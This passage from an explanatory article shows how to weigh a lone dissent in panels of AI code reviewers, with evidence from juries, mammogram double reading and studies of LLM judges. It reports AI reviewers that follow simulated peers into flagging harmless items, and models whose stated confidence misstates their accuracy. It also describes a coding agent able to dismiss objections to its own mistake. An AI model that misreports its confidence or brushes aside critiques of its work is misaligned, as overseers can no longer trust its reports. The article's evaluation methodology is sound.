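A prosecutor's review of split verdicts gives another rough measure. Jason Williams, the district attorney in New Orleans, promised to re-examine about 350 split verdicts, and his office had reviewed about half by 2023, according to WHYY. In roughly 10% of the reviewed cases, the office sent the case for retrial or dismissed it because it had become clear that the person had not committed the crime. In another 65%, it dropped part of the conviction in exchange for a guilty plea to the next lesser charge. Some holdouts may have been right that the charge was too severe,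 even though the defendant had committed a crime. But prosecutors may also offer such deals to avoid a new trial, and without a similar review of unanimous verdicts, nobody can tell whether 10% is unusually high.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast-cancer screening is a better test because a biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows who was right. In the Norwegian programme described earlier, two radiologists score each mammogram from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher counts as a flag. The cancer rates given earlier covered only the women recalled after the consensus step. The fuller data in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* make it possible to include the flags dismissed at that step.

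Exactly one reader flagged the images of 35,818 women, and further tests found cancer in 697 of them, or 1.9%. Both readers flagged the images of 14,204 women, of whom 2,327 had cancer, or 16.4%. Women flagged by both readers were more than eight times as likely to be diagnosed with cancer as women flagged by only one. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers an earlier set of about a million Norwegian screenings. Its figures work out to 2.4% for one flag, close to the English audit's 2.3%, and 19.5% for two.

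Some of the dismissed flags may also have been right, so the next table adds cancers that appeared within two years or at the next screening.

| Initial readings | Women | Cancers found at that screening | Cancers found later | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 437,096 | 0 | 2,385 | 0.5% |
| One flag | 35,818 | 697 | 340 | 2.9% |
| Two flags | 14,204 | 2,327 | 54 | 16.8% |

The table leaves out 148 later cancers in women who had been recalled but not found to have cancer. Some of the later cancers it includes were probably new, so 2.9% may overstate how often a lone reader had seen a real tumour. A woman with one flag was still about five times as likely to have cancer as a woman with none, but about 97% of women with one flag were not diagnosed with cancer in this period.

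In Louisiana, by comparison, a split conviction was only about 1.6 times as likely to be wrongful as a unanimous one. This may be because jurors had already deliberated when they voted, while the radiologists scored the images before they conferred. Jurors who doubted the defendant's guilt may have given way, which would make some unanimous convictions look safer than they were.

How often a lone flag is right also depends on how readily readers raise one. Radiology Business reports on a study in which doctors found cancer in 108 (4.2%) of the 2,565 women whose split readings were discussed at consensus meetings. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screenings, the second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 (13%) found cancer. The two readers in that study recalled only 3.6% of women, whereas in Norway at least one reader flagged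 10.3%. A stricter threshold probably explains part of the higher success rate, but it may also lead readers to miss more cancers.

Programmes also differ in how much they depend on lone flags. Lone flags accounted for 23% of the cancers found at screening in Norway, but 8.5% (57 of 670) in a British audit, *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013).

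The Norwegian cancers that only one reader flagged tended to be less advanced. The invasive tumours had a median diameter of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those that both readers flagged, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes (16% against 24%). A quarter of the cancers that only one reader flagged were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, compared with 16% of those that both flagged. Some of these in situ cancers would never have become dangerous, so a biopsy can confirm that the lone reader was right without showing that the finding helped the patient.

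Doctors also diagnosed cancer in 735 women whom neither reader had flagged, within two years and before their next screening. Many of these tumours may have been too small to see at screening or may not yet have existed. In earlier studies, specialists who knew that a cancer had appeared could see it on the previous images in 20% to 25% of cases. At that rate, about 150 to 180 of these cancers were visible at screening and both readers missed them. The capture–recapture formula, applied to the cancers found at screening and assuming that each reader flagged about the same number, would have given only about 50.

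## Telling a real defect from noise in a single dissent

The engineer can use the vote count, one flag and four passes, to estimate how likely a defect is. To learn more, she has to examine the dissenting reviewer's objection that the new login code skips the password check for accounts with no email address.

When only one reviewer objects, the objection could have any of four causes. The code may have the fault the reviewer describes. The objection may have arisen by chance, since language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same model might pass the same code on another run. The model may be biased, with a tendency to flag authentication whatever the code does, for example. Or the question may be ambiguous, so that people who know the service well would also disagree about whether the behaviour is a fault.

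| Source of the dissent | Most useful test | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Real defect | Check the stated reason against evidence from outside the panel | A test fails on the changed code and passes after a repair |
| Random variation | Run the same reviewer again several times | The objection seldom returns |
| Standing bias | Look at the reviewer's votes on work known to be sound | The same kind of objection often appears there too |
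| Ambiguous item or criterion | Ask several qualified people separately | They disagree, even once they have the same evidence |

The engineer can also ask a fresh reviewer to judge the objection, without revealing who raised it or how the panel voted. This reviewer should reject an objection that came from one model's quirk, but may accept one that rests on a mistake many models share.

### Running the dissenter again

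The prompt for each rerun has to leave out the earlier objection, because models tend to stick to an answer labeled as their own. An objection that a model raises by chance in 10% of runs will appear in at least three of five reruns less than 1% of the time. An objection that it raises in 80% of runs will appear that often 94% of the time.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its most common one. One model gave the same verdict every time on eight tasks and the other on ten, but each model also had eight tasks where more than a fifth of its verdicts went against its usual choice. On average, it took a majority vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

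Those figures may overstate how much a defect review varies. The models were small and are now old, and Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The order of the two answers also changed between runs, so some reversals may reflect a bias toward whichever answer came first.

Real defects can fail the rerun test too. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the overlap between sessions implies that a second session with the same model found only about 68% to 77% of the errors the first session had correctly identified. A single rerun would therefore have made about a quarter to a third of those errors look like noise.

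Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built this trade-off into the launch version of its reviewer, Bugbot. It ran eight passes over each change, with the parts of the change in a different random order each time, and dropped any bug that only one pass had found. If each pass has a 10% chance of finding a particular bug, exactly one of the eight will find it 38% of the time and two or more will find it 19% of the time. The rule therefore drops such a bug in about two-thirds of the cases where at least one pass finds it.

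An objection that a reviewer repeats on every run may still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Yet both were biased by whether an answer came first or second, which moved their choices 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. The researchers had set the randomness of the models' output to zero, which makes a verdict more likely to repeat but not more accurate. The engineer should run the rerun test with the settings that produced the original objection.

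A reviewer's reason for doubting code can also be wrong every time. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment on a function that used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were sorted, missed the real fault and declared the function correct. The correct method depended on a convention that nobody had given the reviewer.

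### Asking a fresh reviewer

The engineer should turn the objection into a checkable claim: "If an account has no email address, someone can log in to it without the correct password." A fresh reviewer then has to follow only one path through the code, while the original five had to search for any fault. The engineer should not tell the fresh reviewer that the vote was four to one, so that the reviewer doesn't just side with the majority.

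The instructions can also require evidence for a rejection. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical software bugs, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to look for false positives among its records. The model could remove a record only by citing an accepted kind of evidence, such as the output of a command it had run. The developers' descriptions of the fix did not count. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) narrows the question by comparing the evidence at the points where the models' reasoning diverges. In the login case, that could be the line where the four other reviewers believed the password check took place.

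Cloudflare recommends using one model to find a possible security flaw and a different one to validate it. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how much a second model can add. They had one small model answer a question, then calculated how improbable another model rated the words of that answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, this score was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the first model's uncertainty about its own answer gave 59%.

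The gain varied with the models and the task. When Qwen-7B read answers from OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer, the figure was 90%, compared with 50% for OLMo's own uncertainty. On some trivia questions, the answering model's own uncertainty was the better signal. In a test on maths problems, asking the second model whether the answer was correct worked much worse than measuring its surprise. But many commercial models don't provide the word probabilities needed to measure surprise, so the engineer may have to ask the model directly.

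A second reviewer is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested systems that passed a model's uncertain verdicts to a second model. Even with the best possible threshold for passing them on, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for choosing among 12 answers from one model. Choosing by agreement across different models found the right answer more often than the other practical methods on every benchmark that still left room for improvement. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors.

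### How confident the dissenter is

It is easy to ask the dissenter how sure it is, but the answer is hard to interpret. In a test described in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the court holding that fitted a legal passage, or abstain if none did. When no option was correct, it picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. Across 1,000 items, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with 7 and 8 for two models built to return probabilities.

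Rejecting answers with confidence below 90% removed many of Luna's wrong picks. But the right cut-off depends on the model and the task, and finding it requires examples with known answers. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that five open models' stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and about equally to agreement among the models. A dissenter that predicts the others will disagree might therefore report low confidence even when it is right.

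### Checking the reason against outside evidence

For code, the clearest check is a test based on the objection. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes how to turn a written review comment into a test that must fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code. If the test does not do both, a coding model revises it using the error messages. The test must pass on the fixed code because a badly written test may fail on any version.

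For the login change, the test would create an account with no email address and try to log in with a wrong password. If the objection is correct, the login succeeds and the test fails. Running the same test on the previous version shows whether the change introduced the fault or the service already had it. In mathematics, a proof checker can do a similar job by verifying each step, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

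When an engineer can't run a test to settle a dissent, they can still check whether the dissenter's quotations are real and whether its reasoning supports its verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) automates both checks. It searches the source for each quoted passage and counts how many steps of the reasoning agree with the conclusion, then combines these results with a few other features, such as the number of hedging words, into a confidence score. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the score ranked a right verdict above a wrong one 72%, 74% and 91% of the time on three public datasets. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer did so 37%, 52% and 51% of the time.

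On three kinds of factual check at the job site Indeed, where the researchers work, the method flagged 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, and those verdicts included 71% to 88% of its errors. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on data with known answers, so results on new data may be worse. The method was also weaker on questions of style, and it did slightly worse than guessing on a check for exaggerated promises. Even a real quotation may not support the reviewer's conclusion.

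Expert confirmation varies in quality. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One wrote that an inspection of the code fully confirmed an AI reviewer's claim of data leakage, meaning that information from the test data had influenced the model being tested. Another judged an objection correct without having read all the code. Some checked objections using Claude Code, itself an AI tool. A team that records confirmed defects should therefore note how each one was confirmed.

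Whether developers act on a flag is even weaker evidence that the defect is real. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports that developers resolved 78% of Bugbot's flagged bugs before merging the code, compared with 31% to 63% for five competing products. Zhao treats unresolved flags as false positives. But developers can ignore a real bug or make a harmless change to clear a false flag, and a language model classified which bugs were resolved.

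*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that an automated judge search the web for evidence only when it is uncertain, and pass the item to a person if it remains uncertain. The method uses human-labeled examples to set the uncertainty thresholds, so that the error rate among the judge's verdicts should stay below a chosen limit. That guarantee requires new items to resemble the labeled ones.

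### The reviewer's usual leaning

To recognise a standing bias, the engineer needs to see how the dissenter judged work whose quality is already known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate a model's error rates by comparing its judgments with human labels on the same items. For a specific objection, the most relevant items are past changes of the same kind, in this case changes to login code.

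Suppose the dissenter reports a missing password check in 60% of the login changes that lack one. If it makes the same complaint about 20% of sound login changes, the complaint multiplies the odds that the check is missing by 3. If it does so for only 2%, the complaint multiplies those odds by 30. The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate from a small sample. Even if the reviewer raised no such complaint about 30 sound changes, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

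In courts, a dissent from a judge who usually sides with the majority is more likely to lead to a rehearing than one from a habitual opponent. Similarly, a reviewer's record of strong bias reduces the weight of its objection but doesn't refute it, since a biased reviewer is sometimes right.

Changing a detail that should make no difference can also reveal a bias. The engineer could rearrange the files or remove the author's name and see whether the objection disappears. Or she could show the dissenting reviewer the previous version of the login code, which did check the password. If the reviewer raises the same objection to that version, the missing check can't be the cause.

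Comparing the dissenter only with the other models will not reveal a bias they all share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and three language models all gave lower average ratings than people did in six of seven sets of graded items. None of these judges would have looked unusually harsh beside the others. Their ratings might have been lower because the criteria contained conventions that the human raters knew and the models did not.

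### When competent people disagree

Some objections concern a criterion that has no single correct interpretation. Everyone on the engineer's team would agree that letting someone log in without the correct password is a defect, but they might not agree on whether the new function is easy to read. When nine students rated the readability of 124 Java snippets, their agreement score was 0.23, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

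That figure comes from *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026), a study of AI judges in software engineering. The study reanalysed ratings of code summaries, commit messages (developers' notes on their changes) and code readability. Earlier studies had combined the human ratings of each item into a single "pooled" label, typically the median or mean, and then measured how well a model agreed with that label.

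A pooled label can represent a view that nobody holds. If six people score a commit message 0, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, the median is 2.5. If that median is treated as the correct answer, a model that answers 2 or 3 will look more accurate than all six raters. Pooling also smooths out individual quirks, so a median is usually easier to agree with than one other person.

Six people rated how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, and on half of the messages their scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. On those messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the human raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. He et al. then compared each person with the median of the other five, which is much closer to how they had scored GPT-4. Human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In a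 direct comparison with individual raters, GPT-4 kept a small lead of 0.07.

Selecting disputed items also distorts comparisons between a model and human raters. The raters' agreement is low on these items because they were chosen for the raters' disagreement, whereas the model's ratings play no part in the choice. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put one human rater in the model's place and used the other two to select disputed code summaries. The human stand-in appeared to lead the other raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead in the same test was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so its apparent advantage was not evidence of better judgement.

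Across all items, the best model from each original study scored below the comparable human baseline, although the gap for readability could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

Pooled labels can therefore make a reviewer seem more reliable on disputed items than it is, and they can mark a lone dissent as an error when several people would have agreed with it. The individual ratings are more informative. If the team has none, the engineer can ask three or four colleagues to answer the question separately, before they see the panel's votes.

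When human reviewers split, the question may be ambiguous, or some of them may have missed a defect. The engineer can show them all the same evidence and ask again. If a failing test brings them into agreement, some had missed a defect. If they accept the facts and still differ, the criterion needs a clearer definition. The accepted label may also be out of date. When Qi and colleagues made some of their checks stricter, the model disagreed with the human labels more often, and later review confirmed that 67 labels were outdated.

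### The "surprisingly popular" answer

A panel may contain a knowledgeable minority that a majority vote would overrule. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to identify such a minority without outside evidence. Each voter gives an answer and also predicts how the others will vote. The method chooses the answer that receives more votes than the voters' average prediction.

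Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people in their study wrongly answered yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who answered no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority.

Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. Voters who know these two figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict that between 60% and 90% of people answer yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%. This makes "yes" less popular than predicted and "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

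Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also proved that the method finds the answer best supported by the evidence, but the proof assumes ideal voters. Their simulations came close to perfect accuracy only with large groups.

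A panel of five reviewers is too small for this method. At the earlier rates (a catch rate of 25%, a false-alarm rate of 4% and a base rate of 7.5%), a reviewer who passes an item should expect about 5% of the others to flag it, and a reviewer who flags it should expect about 11%. With four passes and one flag, the average prediction is about 6%, but the one flag is 20% of the votes. "Defective" would therefore be surprisingly popular after every lone flag, even though five in six of these flags are false alarms. In a panel of thousands, about 25% of independent reviewers would flag a defective item and 4% would flag a sound one, so the method could tell the two apart.

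Trials with language models have been discouraging. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models and also asked the models to predict the vote. No method of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer, including choosing the "surprisingly popular" one, which gets more votes than predicted. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models predicted one another's answers better than they identified the correct ones. The method needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the others will be wrong, and these models rarely produced such a minority.

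Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, inferred models' predictions of each other's answers from how their answers to many questions matched. In a simulation of four voters who were right 60% to 90% of the time on two-option questions, the method using these predictions was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for majority voting. An inverse version, based on what each voter would have predicted after giving a different answer, reached 90.5%. On real exam questions where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option, the inverse version was right 18.7% of the time and majority voting 17.2%, so it recovered very few correct minority answers.

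### The login objection, test by test

At the earlier rates, the chance of a defect starts at 16%. The engineer runs the dissenter five more times, and it reports the missing password check in four of them. Suppose that in the team's records, 80% of objections to real defects recur this often, but so do 40% of false alarms, because a model can misread code the same way each time. The result doubles the odds of a defect, which raises the probability to 27%.

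Next, she gives the claim to a fresh model, which confirms it. If fresh reviewers confirm 75% of real defects and 25% of false alarms, the probability that the defect is real rises to 53%. But that calculation treats the two results as independent, and a misreading that recurs may also be easy for another model to make. If fresh reviewers accept half of the recurring false alarms, the probability is only 36%.

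The dissenter has no record of similar complaints about the team's earlier correct changes, which makes a standing bias less likely. Three colleagues agree that nobody should be able to log in without the right password, so the criterion is clear. The engineer then runs the test with a wrong password. The new code lets the user in, while the previous version and a repaired version both refuse the login, so the four passing reviews carry little weight.

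The same objection could have been persuasive but false. Perhaps another part of the service, which the reviewers never saw, rejects accounts with no email address before they reach the new code. The dissenter would repeat its objection on every run, quote the code accurately and probably convince a fresh model with the same limited view. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 32% linked incorrect AI comments to missing project knowledge and 28% to code or documentation outside the change. A failing test could also mislead if it called the new function directly, because it would skip the earlier check. The engineer should therefore run the test through the service's normal login page.

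A reviewer may also be right to reject a program but misidentify the fault, for instance by blaming the wrong line. Farrag found a new defect in each of 39 programs, and in 10 of them, none of the models that had rejected the program had named that defect. An engineer who disproves the stated reason for a rejection has therefore not shown that the code is sound.

Farrag's figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a defect is after a flag's stated reason has been disproved. Suppose that about a quarter of correct flags come with a wrong reason, and that nearly every mistaken flag does. Disproving the reason then cuts the odds of a defect by about three quarters. For a lone flag among five reviewers, the probability falls from 16% to about 5%, which is below the base rate but still twice the probability for an item that nobody flagged.

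## Rules for escalating a split decision

After the engineer disproves the stated reason for a lone flag, about a 5% chance of a defect remains. Whether she should keep looking depends on what a missed defect would cost. A closer review is worth paying for when

p × L > C

where *p* is the probability that the panel's verdict is wrong, *L* is the loss if nobody catches the error, and *C* is the cost of the review. Put another way, a missed error has to cost more than 1 / p reviews. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, credit cost-based thresholds of this kind to work by Chow in 1970 and Elkan in 2001.

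In the engineer's panel of five, an item with one flag has a 16% chance of being defective, so a closer review is worthwhile if a missed defect would cost more than about 6 reviews. For an item with no flags, the threshold is 43 reviews. If a closer review costs $20, the middle of Anthropic's price range, these thresholds are about $126 and $870. A flaw that lets strangers into customers' accounts would cost far more than either, so by this rule a change to the login service deserves a closer review even when all five models pass it.

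The rule assumes that the closer review always finds the error. If it finds only 60% of errors, the threshold for a lone flag rises from about 6 reviews to about 10. A closer review may also reject sound work. Let *r* be the share of errors it finds, *e* the chance that it rejects a sound item, and *W* the cost of the wasted rework. The full condition is then

p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × e × W

The loss also depends on which way the panel erred. If four reviewers wrongly flag an item and one passes it, the team wastes time on a repair, but no defect reaches its users. A team should therefore set separate thresholds for suspect passes and suspect rejections.

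### Break-even points for nine models

Kohli's error rates for the panel of nine models give a break-even point for each two-way split.

| Vote | Majority wrong | Review pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 9.1% | 11 reviews |
| 8–1 | 21.3% | 4.7 reviews |
| 7–2 | 37.1% | 2.7 reviews |
| 6–3 | 35.4% | 2.8 reviews |
| 5–4 | 53.4% | 1.9 reviews |

Other teams can't simply copy these figures, because how reliable a vote is depends on the task. In *LLMs as a Jury*, when four models from different developers all gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of competition maths problems, 76.9% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro (a broad exam). The break-even points are therefore about 200, 4.3 and 3.4 reviews. A unanimous answer on MMLU-Pro was more likely to be wrong than an 8–1 vote in Kohli's panel.

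### Comparing escalation rules

Rechecking every split vote among Kohli's 1,000 items would mean reviewing 681 items, which would contain about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. A random 681 items would contain about 191. The next table compares several rules, again assuming that closer review would catch every error in the items checked. The last three columns add the number of reviews to the harm from the errors that remain, expressed as an equivalent number of reviews.

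| Rule | Reviews | Errors reached | Total cost if a missed error costs 3 reviews | 8 reviews | 15 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 840 | 2,240 | 4,200 |
| 100 random unanimous items | 100 | 9 | 913 | 2,268 | 4,165 |
| Two or more dissents | 503 | 213 | 704 | 1,039 | 1,508 |
| Any dissent | 681 | 251 | 768 | 913 | 1,116 |
| Any dissent, plus 100 random unanimous items | 781 | 260 | 841 | 941 | 1,081 |
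| Review everything | 1,000 | 280 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If missing an error is as bad as doing 3 extra reviews, the team does best to wait for a second dissent before checking an item. If it is as bad as 8 extra reviews, the team should check every split, and if it is as bad as 15, the team should check every item. Random checks of unanimous items find few errors for the effort, and their main use is to measure how many errors the other rules miss.

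These totals come from an unusually hard set of items. Routine work would produce far fewer split votes.

Another option is to escalate only when particular reviewers dissent. Kohli did not report which model dissented on each item, but Shu's comparison of code reviewers illustrates the trade-off. Among 1,000 programs like Shu's, 196 would be wrong. The lenient GLM would flag about 105 programs and catch 86 of the wrong ones, or 1.2 reviews per error caught. The strict Doubao would flag 526 and catch about 153, or 3.4 reviews per error caught. Escalating only GLM's flags would require far fewer reviews but miss more than half of the errors, which makes sense only if missed errors do little harm.

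### Referral and veto

One reviewer's dissent can either send an item to closer review (a referral) or reject it outright (a veto). In the earlier panel of five, at least one reviewer flags 2,280 of 10,000 items, and 1,708 of those are sound. If one flag is enough to reject an item, about three in four rejections are mistakes. If one flag only refers the item, the closer review can clear most of the sound ones, though it may also clear some that are defective.

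Letting a single reviewer veto a piece of work is reasonable when redoing the work takes less effort than investigating the objection. This may be true of machine-written database queries, since a model can write another in seconds. *Vibe Coding on Trial* tested one-vote vetoes by committees of one to six open models on 492 such queries. Some models judging alone passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five let through far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones, because each added judge could veto a query the others had passed.

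The best committee for one query-writing model was not always the best for another. One model, CodeLlama, did no better than chance when it judged its own queries. A team that relies on a single model to write its code should therefore test the committee on that model's work.

Some rules require more than one vote but less than a majority. Jain and colleagues tested a veto that takes 4 of 14 models, and New York applies the same idea to referrals by requiring two dissents for an appeal. For most panels, referral is a safer default than a veto, because a lone flag is usually a false alarm. But a reproducible failing test should be able to block a change by itself, whichever reviewer proposed the test.

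### Multi-model review in use

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's review service, describes a referral system. The service checks its findings for false positives and posts those that pass, each with a severity label. It never blocks a change by itself, but a team can write a rule to stop a release based on the number of serious findings. Anthropic reports that the share of its own code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the service. That figure counts comments, so it doesn't show how many more defects the company caught.

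GitHub introduced its cross-developer reviewer, Rubber Duck, in April 2026. The coding agent calls it sparingly, mainly after drafting a plan, after making a complex change, and after writing tests but before running them. In one project, the reviewer found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which silently dropped three of four search categories from every query.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison did not include a second Claude model as reviewer, so some of the gain may have come from having any reviewer at all. The following month, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with a Claude model reviewing a GPT model's work.

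According to GitHub's *Rubber duck*, the coding agent receives the critique and can act on it. This keeps false alarms from halting the work, but it also lets the model that made a mistake dismiss the objection to it. When an error could have serious consequences, a team could send unresolved objections to a person instead.

Model Council, a feature of Microsoft's Researcher tool, has a GPT model and a Claude model investigate the same question separately, then gives the user both full reports and a summary. With both reports, the user can see a disagreement that a merged answer might have hidden.

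### Collecting votes and reasons

Each reviewer should vote before it sees any other verdict, and the system should store that vote even if a discussion follows. Otherwise, the break-even points no longer apply, since a unanimous vote may have begun as a split. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six open models a message in which simulated peers all gave the same wrong verdict. The majority vote then flagged every harmless item as unsafe, up from about a fifth when the models voted alone. The models followed peers who called an item unsafe much more readily than peers who called it safe, so shared context can spread false alarms as well as suppress real objections.

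For the same reason, the team should remove labels such as "already approved" or "high risk" from anything the reviewers read before they vote.

A dissenting reviewer should also have to give a checkable reason. For code, the reason could include the file and line, an input that triggers the fault, and the result the reviewer expects. Anthropic suggests that teams require a file and line number for any claim about what the code does, so that the reviewer can't infer the behavior from a function's name. The diagnostic tests in the previous section all start from such a claim.

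A flag with a missing or mistaken reason should move down the queue but stay in the record, because reviewers sometimes reject faulty code for the wrong reason. Reviewers should also be able to report that the evidence is mixed or insufficient. A system that discarded such votes as abstentions would lose warnings like those the outvoted models gave in *Cherry-pick Override*.

### Choosing the second reviewer

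Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, answered each question eight times with the options in different orders. It gave the same wrong answer every time on 21% to 22% of all questions. When all eight answers agreed, they were wrong about 37% of the time. That rate was 18% to 22% for the language models in the comparison.

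Li and colleagues measured how much a different, stronger model adds on JudgeBench, a test in which a model compares pairs of answers to hard questions about science, logic, maths and code. Jev misjudged 75 of 350 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 60 of those correctly. Escalating from Jev to Astra can't fix the other 15 errors, because both models made them.

This looks more encouraging than Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that other models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident mistakes. Jev's confidence may explain the difference. Across three test sets, Jev gave its answer a probability below 60% on 214 items and got 96 of them wrong. GPT-6 got 63 of those 96 right. On the 2,332 items where Jev reported complete certainty, the two models were right or wrong together on all but two. A second model therefore helped mainly where the first was already unsure. Some of the shared errors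 were probably mistakes in the answer key, since human checkers found that such mistakes were common in one of the sets.

Li and colleagues' system withholds the first judge's verdict from the second. The second judge has less information as a result, but the first verdict can't sway it toward agreement. When the whole panel is confident, new evidence is likely to help more than another opinion, as with Zhou and Lin's reference texts. An engineer can get such evidence by running the code.

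### Setting the threshold on known cases

Setting a confidence threshold requires labelled examples from the team's own work. Li and colleagues used about 100 examples per task to choose the confidence level at which they would accept Jev's verdict. They wanted the combined system to lose at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with sending everything to GPT-6.

Li and colleagues required even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, which left about a 5% risk of losing more than that on new items. With so few examples, simply picking the lowest threshold that meets the target on them would raise that risk to about 45%. On one task, a threshold of 90% lost exactly two points on the examples, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3 points, so they raised the threshold to 95%, which lost none.

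They then ran the procedure on 570 new pairs from two harder tasks. It matched GPT-6's accuracy while escalating 74% of the pairs, which saved only a quarter of the cost. On easier material, a fixed threshold of 90% escalated 23% of items, cost a third as much as GPT-6 and was right 90.2% of the time. Escalating randomly chosen items at the same cost gave 89.0% accuracy. But on long answers that the judges had to check without a reference text, Jev's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors, so no threshold would have helped.

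Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a formal guarantee. Their judges decide which of two texts people would prefer, and the method sets a confidence threshold as follows:

1. Collect several hundred items that people have already judged.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and count how often the model disagrees with the human majority on the items it would decide.
3. Calculate the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible given the size of that sample.
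4. Relax the threshold step by step, and stop before this upper limit exceeds the rate the team will tolerate.

If a model's confidence on an item is below the threshold, the item goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. Let α be the tolerated rate of disagreement and δ the accepted risk that the calibration fails. The system is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to agree with people on at least a share 1 − α of the items it decides.

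On summaries of online posts, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement, with δ at 10%. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test items, the system met the target 90.8% of the time. It decided 55.7% of the items and left the rest undecided. GPT-4 alone, using the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper limit, met the target only 47.5% of the time.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items come from the same source as the new items. Jung and colleagues tested one violation by calibrating on texts from some models and judging texts from others, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. A new programming language or a change in what the team considers a defect could have a larger effect. The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, who may share a mistake. It covers the decided items as a group, so the error rate could be much higher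 on login code than on everything else.

Jung and colleagues measured the confidence of single models, but their proof also holds for other measures, including a panel's vote count, as long as errors generally become rarer as confidence rises. Suppose a team used Kohli's 1,000 items for calibration, aimed for 85% accuracy (at most 15% errors) and accepted a 10% risk of missing that target. The 319 unanimous items include 29 errors, and the upper limit on their error rate is about 11.5%, so the team could accept unanimous verdicts. Adding the 8–1 votes gives 67 errors in 497 items. That is an observed error rate of 13.5%, but the upper limit is about 15.7%, which misses the target. The team would therefore have to escalate every split vote and settle only 32% of items automatically.

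### Auditing unanimous passes

Rules that escalate only split decisions miss the errors that every reviewer made, but the team can estimate how many there are by auditing a random sample of unanimous passes. If it audits one pass in ten, each defect it finds represents about ten among all the unanimous passes.

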